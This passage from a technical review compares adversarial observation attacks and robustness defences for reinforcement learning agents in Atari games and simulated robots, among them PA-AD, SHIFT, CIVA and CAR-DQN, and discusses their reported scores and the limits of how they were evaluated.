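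This result covers one game, and the largest gain came from the kind of attack the agent trained against. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may adapt to the type of attacker it meets in training, and their results on robots show that it does. On Ant, an ATLA agent scored 3,765 under SA-RL, its training partner, but only 220 under PA-AD. The PA-ATLA agent scored 3,694 under SA-RL and 2,986 under PA-AD. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent scored 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under SA-RL, which it had not trained against.

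### Later defences on images

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, trace a DQN's weakness to the way it averages its errors. A DQN learns by reducing the Bellman error, the gap between its Q value for an action and the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Ordinary training reduces the average error. A few inputs with large errors barely affect that average, but they are all an attacker needs. Their method, CAR-DQN, aims to reduce the largest error instead (the "infinity" in the title refers to the norm that measures a list by its largest entry). For each remembered step of play, it looks for the alteration within the budget that makes the error e largest. It then weights the steps in proportion to exp(e/λ), so that those with the largest errors count most.

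In RoadRunner, CAR-DQN scored 49,398 without an attack, 49,456 under PGD with one grey level and 28,588 under PGD with three grey levels. A side experiment suggests that the search for bad alterations matters more than the weighting. When the method weighted all steps equally, the agent still scored 36,760 under PGD with one grey level, while a DQN trained on the ordinary average error scored zero.

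The Atari tests of CAR-DQN used only PGD and MinBest, not PA-AD. This is a serious gap because an agent can score much lower under PA-AD than under MinBest. Sun and colleagues measured 9,808 points for RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner under MinBest with three grey levels, and 1,366 under PA-AD. Li and colleagues report a much higher score, 42,036, for the same agent type, game and budget under MinBest. Both groups used agents that RADIAL's developers had released, but the scores without an attack also differ (39,102 for Sun and colleagues, 46,224 for Li and colleagues), so the networks or the game settings were probably not the same. Until someone tests CAR-DQN against PA-AD, its high Atari scores are evidence only that it resists attacks that don't plan ahead.

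### Later defences on simulated robots

Researchers often use PA-AD to test robot agents. Li and colleagues applied the same idea to these agents in a defence called CAR-PPO, and compared it with earlier defences under six attacks, including PA-AD, SA-RL and Robust Sarsa. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, the best CAR-PPO agent scored 4,860 points under the most damaging of the six attacks, while the plain agent scored −213.

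Training against the strongest possible attacker can make an agent worse at its task. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025), agents trained this way scored 32 to 72 per cent less than ordinary agents when nobody attacked them. On Ant, one such agent scored 1,675 under PA-AD, against −3,107 for the ordinary agent, but only 1,709 without an attack. According to the paper, a very strong attacker makes most changes to the policy look bad, so training gets stuck at mediocre policies that happen to be hard to disturb.

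The proposed remedy is to train against a weaker attacker that, much like MaxDiff, ignores reward. Combining this with some ordinary training produced an Ant agent that scored 5,024 without an attack and 2,825 under PA-AD. A strong attack is therefore useful for testing agents but not always the best one to train against. Training for robustness doesn't have to lower the score without an attack by much, since PA-ATLA's Ant agent scored 5,469 without an attack, close to the plain agent's 5,687.

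Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. If an attacker blinds an agent on a narrow bridge it must cross, the agent can never reach the reward and learns nothing. Their attacks therefore vary in strength from state to state, so that the agent can still obtain a fixed fraction of the reward at stake.

### Do small pixel changes miss the real danger?

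*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the attacks are too limited. Even with a budget of 15 grey levels, a PGD attack on a driving agent's camera image adds noise without changing the scene. The pedestrians stay where they are, so a defence that removes the noise can recover what the agent needs.

Diffusion models suit this job because they learn to turn noisy images back into realistic ones. One such defence, DP-DQN, cleans the image and passes it to an agent trained to assume the worst about what remains uncertain. Another, DMBP, uses the agent's recent frames to help reconstruct the true one.

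The paper proposes an attack called SHIFT, which has no pixel budget. It trains a diffusion model on normal play to generate a plausible next frame from the last four frames and actions. During an attack, it steers generation towards images that make the victim choose an action with a low Q value in the true state. A second network, trained to recognize normal frames, keeps the result realistic.

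SHIFT comes in two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the game's true history and changes a detail, such as adding a car in Freeway so that the chicken waits. SHIFT-I starts from what the victim has already seen and continues an imaginary game in which, for example, the road ahead is clear.

The paper compares these attacks on a DP-DQN agent in Freeway, over 10 runs. A plain DQN scores 34.1 there without an attack. "Actions changed" is the share of steps where the attack altered the agent's choice.

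| Attack | Score | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PA-AD, 1/255 | 30.8 | 6.5% |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

PA-AD changed more of the agent's actions than PGD but did no more harm. With fifteen times the budget, it lowered the agent's score by less than two more points, and two automatic detectors that compare successive frames flagged it. Neither detector flagged SHIFT, or PA-AD at one grey level.

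SHIFT-O's frames were also closer to the true ones than PA-AD's on a standard measure of image similarity, where identical images score 1. SHIFT-O's frames scored 0.999, while PA-AD's scored 0.996 at one grey level and 0.589 at 15. Changing one object completely can alter the whole image less than changing every pixel slightly.

None of this contradicts PA-AD's optimality theorem, which covers only attacks within the same budget. SHIFT can make changes outside that budget, such as turning a dark pixel white. The comparison also covers only one defence in one game, and its meaning depends on whether PA-AD's actor took gradients through the denoiser. An actor that takes gradients only through the agent's network optimizes an image that the network never receives, because the denoiser changes it first. An actor that takes gradients through the denoiser as well might do better.

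SHIFT does not plan ahead. Like MinQ, it relies on the victim's ordinary Q values, so a learned director might make it even stronger.

The work on CAR-DQN uses the same observation about small changes to argue, more hopefully, that making an agent resistant to attack need not lower its score in normal play. If an alteration almost never changes which action is truly best, an agent that always chose the best action would also be robust. SHIFT breaks that assumption by changing what the image shows. If the car is no longer visible, moving forward is the right response to the image, and better training of the policy can't fix that. The agent would need another sensor or some way to notice the deception.

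PA-AD and SHIFT therefore test different weaknesses. PA-AD searches for errors in how the network processes an image that still shows the true scene, while SHIFT exploits the agent's reliance on the image as its only source of information.

### What does a high score under PA-AD certify?

A low score under attack proves that an agent is weak, because a real sequence of altered images produced it. An agent that scores high may still be weak, because this director and actor, with this much training, may have missed a more damaging attack.

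Sun and colleagues suggest using PA-AD as a "detector" of robustness, arguing that an agent that does well against it will very likely do well against other attacks. The results on robots don't support this as a general rule. In the CAR-PPO experiments, PA-AD was the most harmful of the six attacks in only 7 of the 20 tests on hardened agents, compared with 8 for SA-RL and 5 for Robust Sarsa.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports that a hardened Ant agent scored 5,152 under a PA-AD attacker trained with one reinforcement learning algorithm and 3,684 under one trained with another. A PGD attack on its Q values, which needs no trained attacker, lowered its score to 2,757. PA-AD may be a more reliable test for image-based agents than for robots, where SA-RL learns well and competing attacks are much stronger than on Atari. But most of the Atari evidence on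 hardened agents comes from the small set of tests by Sun and colleagues.

A thorough search requires many attackers. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers for each defence and task, and evaluates each attacker over 1,000 episodes. The PA-AD attackers take about 935 CPU-hours, or 43 minutes each. Sun and colleagues had trained 50 attackers for each robot task. A search of this size on Atari would probably take far more computation, because the directors there learn from images.

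Standard tools make it easy to skip this step. The benchmark library *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), released to make robustness tests comparable, includes FGSM, PGD and an attack that changes only the most influential inputs. All three treat each time step separately. Users can add their own attacks, but the library includes no learned attacker. Its first benchmark covers two tasks whose inputs are 8 and 25 numbers rather than images.

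Unlike testing with attacks, certification can guarantee that no perturbation within the budget will change an agent's action. The bounds it uses are cautious, though, so a low certification rate doesn't prove that an agent is weak. One version of CAR-DQN kept 1,243 of its 1,307 points in BankHeist under a PGD attack with a budget of one grey level, although the bounds certified none of its actions.

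Neither the attack results nor the certified bounds cover changes outside the budget. In BankHeist, PA-AD did not lower SA-DQN's score with changes of one grey level, and the bounds certified over 98 per cent of the agent's actions. SHIFT-O, which makes changes outside that budget, left an SA-DQN agent with 3 points in the same game, in a set-up where a plain DQN scored 680 without an attack.

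## What other ways of shrinking the search have been tried on images?

PA-AD's director chooses how to shift the victim's actions, which is a much smaller search than choosing every pixel's value. Other attacks on image-based agents shrink the search in different ways.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | What gradients do | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | Which way to push the victim's actions | Find the pixel changes at each step | The victim's network and games with the victim |
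| Two-stage attack | How to play the game as badly as possible | Find the pixel changes at each step | The victim's network and its own copy of the game |
| Feature attack | Which object to move by one pixel | Nothing | Games with the victim and hand-made features |
| Generator network | The whole perturbation | Train the generator through the victim | The victim's network and games with the victim |
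| Sequence model | The perturbation, given recent events | Train the model through the victim | The victim's network and records of earlier attacks |
| Subspace attack | A few dozen useful pixel patterns | Find the patterns, then mix them at each step | The victim's network and some normal games to watch |

### Plan first, then perturb

The enchanting attack, introduced in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017), steers the victim to a state the attacker has chosen. A generative model predicts future states, a planner uses the predictions to find actions that lead to the chosen state, and targeted perturbations of the victim's observations make it take those actions. Pan and colleagues point out that training the predictive model already takes a lot of computation. The attacker also has to know which state to aim for, whereas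 PA-AD needs only the reward.

Qiaoben and colleagues replaced the predictive model with a policy. In the first stage of their attack, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm plays the game itself with the sign of the reward reversed. It learns a "deceptive policy" π⁻ that scores as low as possible. In the second stage, the attacker perturbs each observation to make the victim imitate that policy. It looks for the observation s̃ within the budget that minimizes

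D_KL(π(· | s̃) ‖ π⁻(· | s))

The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The attacker minimizes it with one FGSM step or ten PGD steps.

The first stage does not involve the victim, so the attacker can use one deceptive policy against every agent that plays the same game. Training that policy on Atari took 1 million steps, compared with 10 million or 40 million for the victims. But unlike PA-AD, this method requires a copy of the game in which the attacker can choose the actions itself.

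Qiaoben and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN, A2C and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. They trained five deceptive policies and reported the one with the median result, to avoid reporting a lucky training run. The scores below are averages over five episodes, and each attack column gives the lowest average that either FGSM or PGD produced.

| Victim and game | Noise level | No attack | Best hand-designed attack | Two-stage attack |
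|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Qbert | 0.007 | 9,402 | 158 | 14 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.004 | 20.5 | −21 | −21 |
| DQN, Space Invaders | 0.012 | 509 | 80 | 0 |
| DQN, BeamRider | 0.014 | 2,252 | 134 | 7 |
| A2C, Qbert | 0.006 | 13,564 | 156 | 47 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.008 | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| A2C, Space Invaders | 0.014 | 634 | 109 | 27 |
| A2C, BeamRider | 0.014 | 15,222 | 208 | 188 |
| PPO, Qbert | 0.002 | 16,999 | 331 | 127 |
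| PPO, Pong | 0.001 | 20.6 | −19 | −21 |
| PPO, Space Invaders | 0.014 | 952 | 172 | 166 |
| PPO, BeamRider | 0.008 | 1,873 | 508 | 365 |

The two-stage attack did at least as much harm as the others in all 12 tests, though a few of its leads are too small to mean much after five episodes. The scores are not comparable with those of Sun and colleagues, because Qiaoben and colleagues limited the overall length of the perturbation. Their noise level appears to be the typical change per pixel, so some pixels can change by much more. Most of their noise levels are also far higher than Sun and colleagues' budgets. On Pong, for example, the noise level for the DQN victim was 0.004, compared with a budget of 0.0002 in the PA-AD experiments.

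The paper compares the two-stage attack with a learned attacker, SA-RL, only on four simulated robots. The two-stage attack did more harm than SA-RL on three of them, including Ant (−841 against −493), but less on HalfCheetah (−315 against −658).

### A theorem without a noise level

The paper's abstract says that the attack is stronger than existing ones "under an appropriate noise level". The noise level does not appear in the theorem, however. The condition instead concerns β₁, the largest relative difference between the attacked victim's action probabilities and those of the deceptive policy:

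β₁ = max over s and a of |π(a | s̃) / π⁻(a | s) − 1|

Let G be the reward that a rival attack leaves the victim, minus the reward of the deceptive policy that the attacker has learned. Let C be the largest average advantage, in any state, of the attacked victim's actions over those of the worst policy. The two-stage attack beats the rival if

√β₁ < [−√2 γC + √(2γ²C² + 4CG(1 − γ)³)] / (2(1 − γ)C)

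The printed theorem has β₁ on the left instead of √β₁ and omits the C before G. The version above follows from solving the paper's bound.

With γ = 0.99, C = 1 and G = 10, the condition requires β₁ to be below about 0.0000005, so the victim has to copy the deceptive policy almost perfectly. A large enough budget might allow that, but the theorem does not give the required size. PA-AD's optimality theorem, by contrast, holds for any budget, provided that the director and the actor both solve their problems exactly.

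### When the victim can't follow the plan

The deceptive policy is trained to earn a low reward, but its training doesn't account for what the attacker can make the victim do. Suppose a victim that always takes its top action starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a bridge over a pit, where crossing earns 10 points and jumping off earns none. The right door leads to two chests, one worth 8 points and the other 3. Perturbations within the budget can change which door and which chest the victim chooses, but they can't make it jump.

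| | Door | Next action | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim without an attack | Left | Crosses | 10 |
| Deceptive policy, playing by itself | Left | Jumps | 0 |
| Victim under the two-stage attack | Left | Crosses | 10 |
| Victim under PA-AD with a trained director | Right | Opens the poor chest | 3 |

The deceptive policy goes left because it can jump. The victim also goes left, but then crosses the bridge, so the attack does not reduce its reward. More training in the first stage would not help, because that stage does not depend on the attack budget.

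PA-AD's director might also choose a jump at first. The victim would cross the bridge and collect 10 points each time, so the director would learn that the left door is a bad choice for the attacker. MinBest would also succeed here, since it pushes the victim away from its best action in both rooms.

In the two-stage attack, even occasional failures to control the victim may take it to screens that the deceptive policy never saw in training, where that policy may be bad at choosing actions that make the victim lose. The director, by contrast, trains on the screens that the attacked victim reaches.

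The difference disappears if the budget is large enough to make the victim take any action on any screen, because the best director then also plays the game as badly as possible. The DQN scores under the two-stage attack are at or close to the minimum in all four games, which suggests that the attacker had nearly complete control. The PPO agents still scored 166 points in Space Invaders and 365 in BeamRider, perhaps because the attacker could not force some target actions or because the deceptive policies did not play badly enough.

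TSGE, an attack tested by He and colleagues, also uses a deception policy. On Breakout, four kinds of victim scored 6 to 34 points under TSGE and 46 to 66 under their version of PA-AD. This is some evidence for planning first, but FGSM also beat PA-AD in these tests, so their version of PA-AD may not have been strong.

### Learning from a few features

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, reduced a Pong screen to four numbers, two for the position of the ball and one for the height of each bat. A filter that detects outlines finds these objects in the image. At each step, the attacker may change one of the four numbers by one pixel, for example by showing a bat one pixel higher than it is, so it has at most eight alterations to choose from.

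An ordinary DQN learned the attack without access to the victim's network. After 500 episodes of training, it had lowered the victim's score from the top to nearly the lowest possible.

As in SA-RL, the attacker learned from reward alone which altered observation to show. The result therefore supports the view that SA-RL fails on Atari because it has too many possible perturbations to choose from. But the attacker also received four numbers instead of an image, which made its task easier to learn, so the smaller set of choices may not fully explain the result.

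Moving a bat by one pixel changes a few pixels almost completely, so the attack exceeds the tiny per-pixel budgets of the PA-AD experiments. But it is more realistic than an attack that needs fractions of a grey level across four frames, because an 8-bit image can store the change and the attacker alters only the newest frame. The attack's main limitation is that someone has to find the features. Four numbers describe Pong almost completely, but a game with many moving objects would need many more.

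Russo and Proutiere also came close to PA-AD's central idea. For a victim that always takes its top action, they showed that the attacker's value for an altered observation is

Q_attacker(s, s̃) = −Q_victim(s, π(s̃))

where Q_victim is the victim's value under the same attack. The altered image matters only through the action it causes. They used this to simplify training, since the attacker can store the victim's action in its records instead of a whole image. For tasks without convenient features, however, their attacker's network still had to output the altered observation. PA-AD makes the action itself the attacker's choice.

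### Training a network to produce the perturbation

A network can learn to output every pixel change if gradients through the victim train it, as in the Pong attack of Tretschk and colleagues. Pan and colleagues used much the same design to minimize the victim's reward. Their network outputs a perturbation h(s), which a bounded function keeps within the budget. For a DQN victim, training reduces the squared error

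[Q(s + h(s), a) − (−r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′ + h(s′), a′))]²

Q is the victim's network, which stays fixed, and only h changes. If the error fell to zero everywhere, the perturbed Q values would measure how much each action helps the attacker. The victim would still take the highest-valued action, but that would now be the action that harms it most.

The error may not be able to fall that far. In a game without negative rewards, the attacker's values can't be above zero, but the victim's network may output positive values for every image within the budget. The method therefore has no guarantee like PA-AD's.

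In the TORCS driving simulator, the trained network did more harm than FGSM and caused more crashes. It is also fast because each perturbation takes one pass through the network and no gradient computation.

Pan and colleagues shrank the search further by using one perturbation for many frames. They estimated gradients on selected early frames, averaged the gradients, and added the resulting pattern to every later frame. They chose the frames whose Q values differed most between actions, since a wrong action loses more reward there. On Pong, choosing from the first 10 frames was enough for a strong attack. On the racing game Enduro, choosing from the first 160 worked better than choosing from the first 10 or 60.

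### Sequence models

In AAT, an attack by He and colleagues, the generating network is a transformer, a network designed for sequences. Its input is the current screen plus earlier states, actions and perturbations. It has several attention windows of different lengths, so it can use both recent and older events.

AAT learns from recorded attacks, which can be as simple as random or FGSM perturbations. For each recorded perturbation, it estimates an advantage A, which is how much better the perturbation worked than usual in that situation. It replaces A with A / (1 + λ|A|) so that a few large overestimates can't dominate the training. During an attack, a second network predicts the highest advantage available on the current screen, and the transformer produces a perturbation to match that advantage. This lets AAT combine the best parts of mediocre recorded attacks.

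On Breakout, the four victim agents scored 6 to 8 points under AAT, 34 to 41 under FGSM, and 356 to 427 without an attack. He et al. attribute AAT's stronger effect to the links between successive perturbations, and they criticize PA-AD for considering only the current state.

That explanation is doubtful for victims without a memory. If the attacker can alter the victim's whole input at every step, a record of the past might make learning easier, but it can't make the strongest possible attack stronger. On the DQN victim, TSGE did about as well as AAT (6.4 points against 6.6), which suggests that a good plan can matter as much as a record. The record could be more useful if the attacker can alter only the newest frame, or if the victim remembers what it has seen.

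### Searching among 32 patterns

*CIVA*, from August 2026, attacks DreamerV3, an agent with a memory. DreamerV3 learns a model of its surroundings and carries a summary of past images from step to step. One part of its network uses this summary to choose actions, and another, the critic, uses it to predict future reward. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers.

The attack first collects 600 frames of the victim playing normally. For each frame, eight PGD steps find a perturbation that lowers the critic's prediction. A singular value decomposition, which finds the patterns that best reproduce a large set of images, then reduces these perturbations to 32 patterns. According to the paper, these capture over 95 per cent of the variation. A small number of patterns is enough because all the perturbations come from gradients through the same network, and successive frames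 are similar.

During the attack, PGD adjusts only the weights of the 32 patterns. CIVA then sets each weight to three quarters of its old value plus one quarter of the value PGD found, so that the perturbation changes smoothly over time.

CIVA relies on the critic to estimate future outcomes, much as MinQ relies on the victim's Q values, and does not learn from the rewards of attacked games. Its goal is also indirect, because a victim whose critic predicts a loss may still choose the right action. Restricting the search to 32 patterns can also exclude the strongest perturbation within the budget, whereas PA-AD's restriction to policy shifts does not.

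The paper tests the parts of the method on a simulated walking robot that sees itself through a camera:

| Version of the attack | Reward lost |
|---|---|
| Full CIVA | 26.1% |
| Without smoothing | 26.8% |
| PGD on all pixels, without smoothing | 12.6% |
| 32 random patterns | 6.9% |
| 32 patterns that lower predicted immediate reward | 4.8% |

PGD on all pixels did less than half as much harm as CIVA, even though it can produce any image that CIVA's 32 patterns can. A thorough search over all pixels should lower the critic's prediction at least as far as CIVA does, so either PGD's search wasn't thorough enough, or lowering the prediction further doesn't make the victim play worse. PGD's images were also closer to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.91 compared with 0.71 for CIVA, so it may have used less of its budget. Smoothing doesn't explain CIVA's advantage, since CIVA did slightly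 more harm without it.

### CIVA's result for "PA-AD"

On Pong, CIVA lowered the DreamerV3 agent's score from 21 to 3. MaxDiff came second, lowering it to 7, while a baseline called PA-AD lowered it only to 17. All the attacks had a budget of 24 grey levels (24/255).

The appendix to *CIVA* shows that the baseline labeled PA-AD is the SA-RL scheme, so the score of 17 doesn't measure the effect of dividing the work between a director and an actor.

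If anything, the result supports that division. It comes from a different group than the original Atari tests and again suggests that an attacker that learns pixel values from reward alone does little harm on images, even with a large budget. But the appendix does not say how long the attacker trained, so it may have needed more training.

The Pong scores also need to be read with some caution. The paper describes them as averages over five episodes, but all six averages under attack are whole numbers. Only about one in five would be whole if the scores varied from episode to episode. On the survival game Crafter, every average ends in .10. The episodes may have had identical scores, or the tables may show single episodes. The attacks also started only at step 200, so the victim kept any points it had won before then.

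### Victims with a memory

An altered image changes a recurrent victim's memory as well as its current action, and *CIVA* argues that the memory dilutes isolated perturbations. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the victim moves up whenever its memory m is above zero, and each new frame changes m to

0.9m + 0.1x

where x is the evidence for "up" in the image. Without an attack, x and m are both 1. Say that the attacker can lower x to −2. One altered frame lowers m to 0.7, so the victim still moves up. If the attacker keeps going, m falls to 0.43, then 0.19, then −0.03, and the victim changes direction on the fourth frame.

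PA-AD could succeed here if its director chose "down" as its target four times in a row. The actor would fail the first three times, but each attempt would lower m. A director that changed its target from frame to frame would undo this progress. The director would also have trouble learning to keep the same target, because the current screen doesn't show how close the victim is to changing direction. It would also need the victim's memory as input, which a white-box attacker can provide.

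In real networks, an image might leave the current action unchanged but alter the memory in a way that misleads the victim for the next 20 steps, while an image that does change the action might barely affect the memory. The director can't specify such a delayed effect because its instructions concern only the current action. It could instead choose a change in the memory, but the memory may consist of thousands of numbers, which would bring back the large search that PA-AD avoids. Alternatively, the actor could compute gradients over several future steps, but it would then need to predict the coming frames. DreamerV3's model of its surroundings might help with that.

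Evidence is mixed on whether memory protects a victim. Russo and Proutiere compared ordinary DQN agents with a recurrent version on two small tasks. Their learned attack reduced reward on MountainCar by 28.5 per cent for the DQN agents and 16.8 per cent for the recurrent agent. On CartPole, the reductions were 16.8 and 14.5 per cent respectively. They tested only one recurrent agent per task, and neither task uses images.

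DreamerV3 is vulnerable to attacks that treat each frame separately. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attacked it on 26 Atari games, mostly with standard methods from image classification. For each game, an automated search chose the method, the budget, and the number of gradient steps and restarts. The victim's normalized loss of reward averaged 0.446 with random settings and 1.034 with the settings found by the search. The strongest method was most often a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

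Some of the weak results for frame-by-frame attacks in *CIVA* may therefore come from poor settings rather than the victim's memory. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the search by Guo and colleagues could also change the budget. Neither study ran PA-AD with its director and actor, so neither shows how well it works against an agent like DreamerV3.
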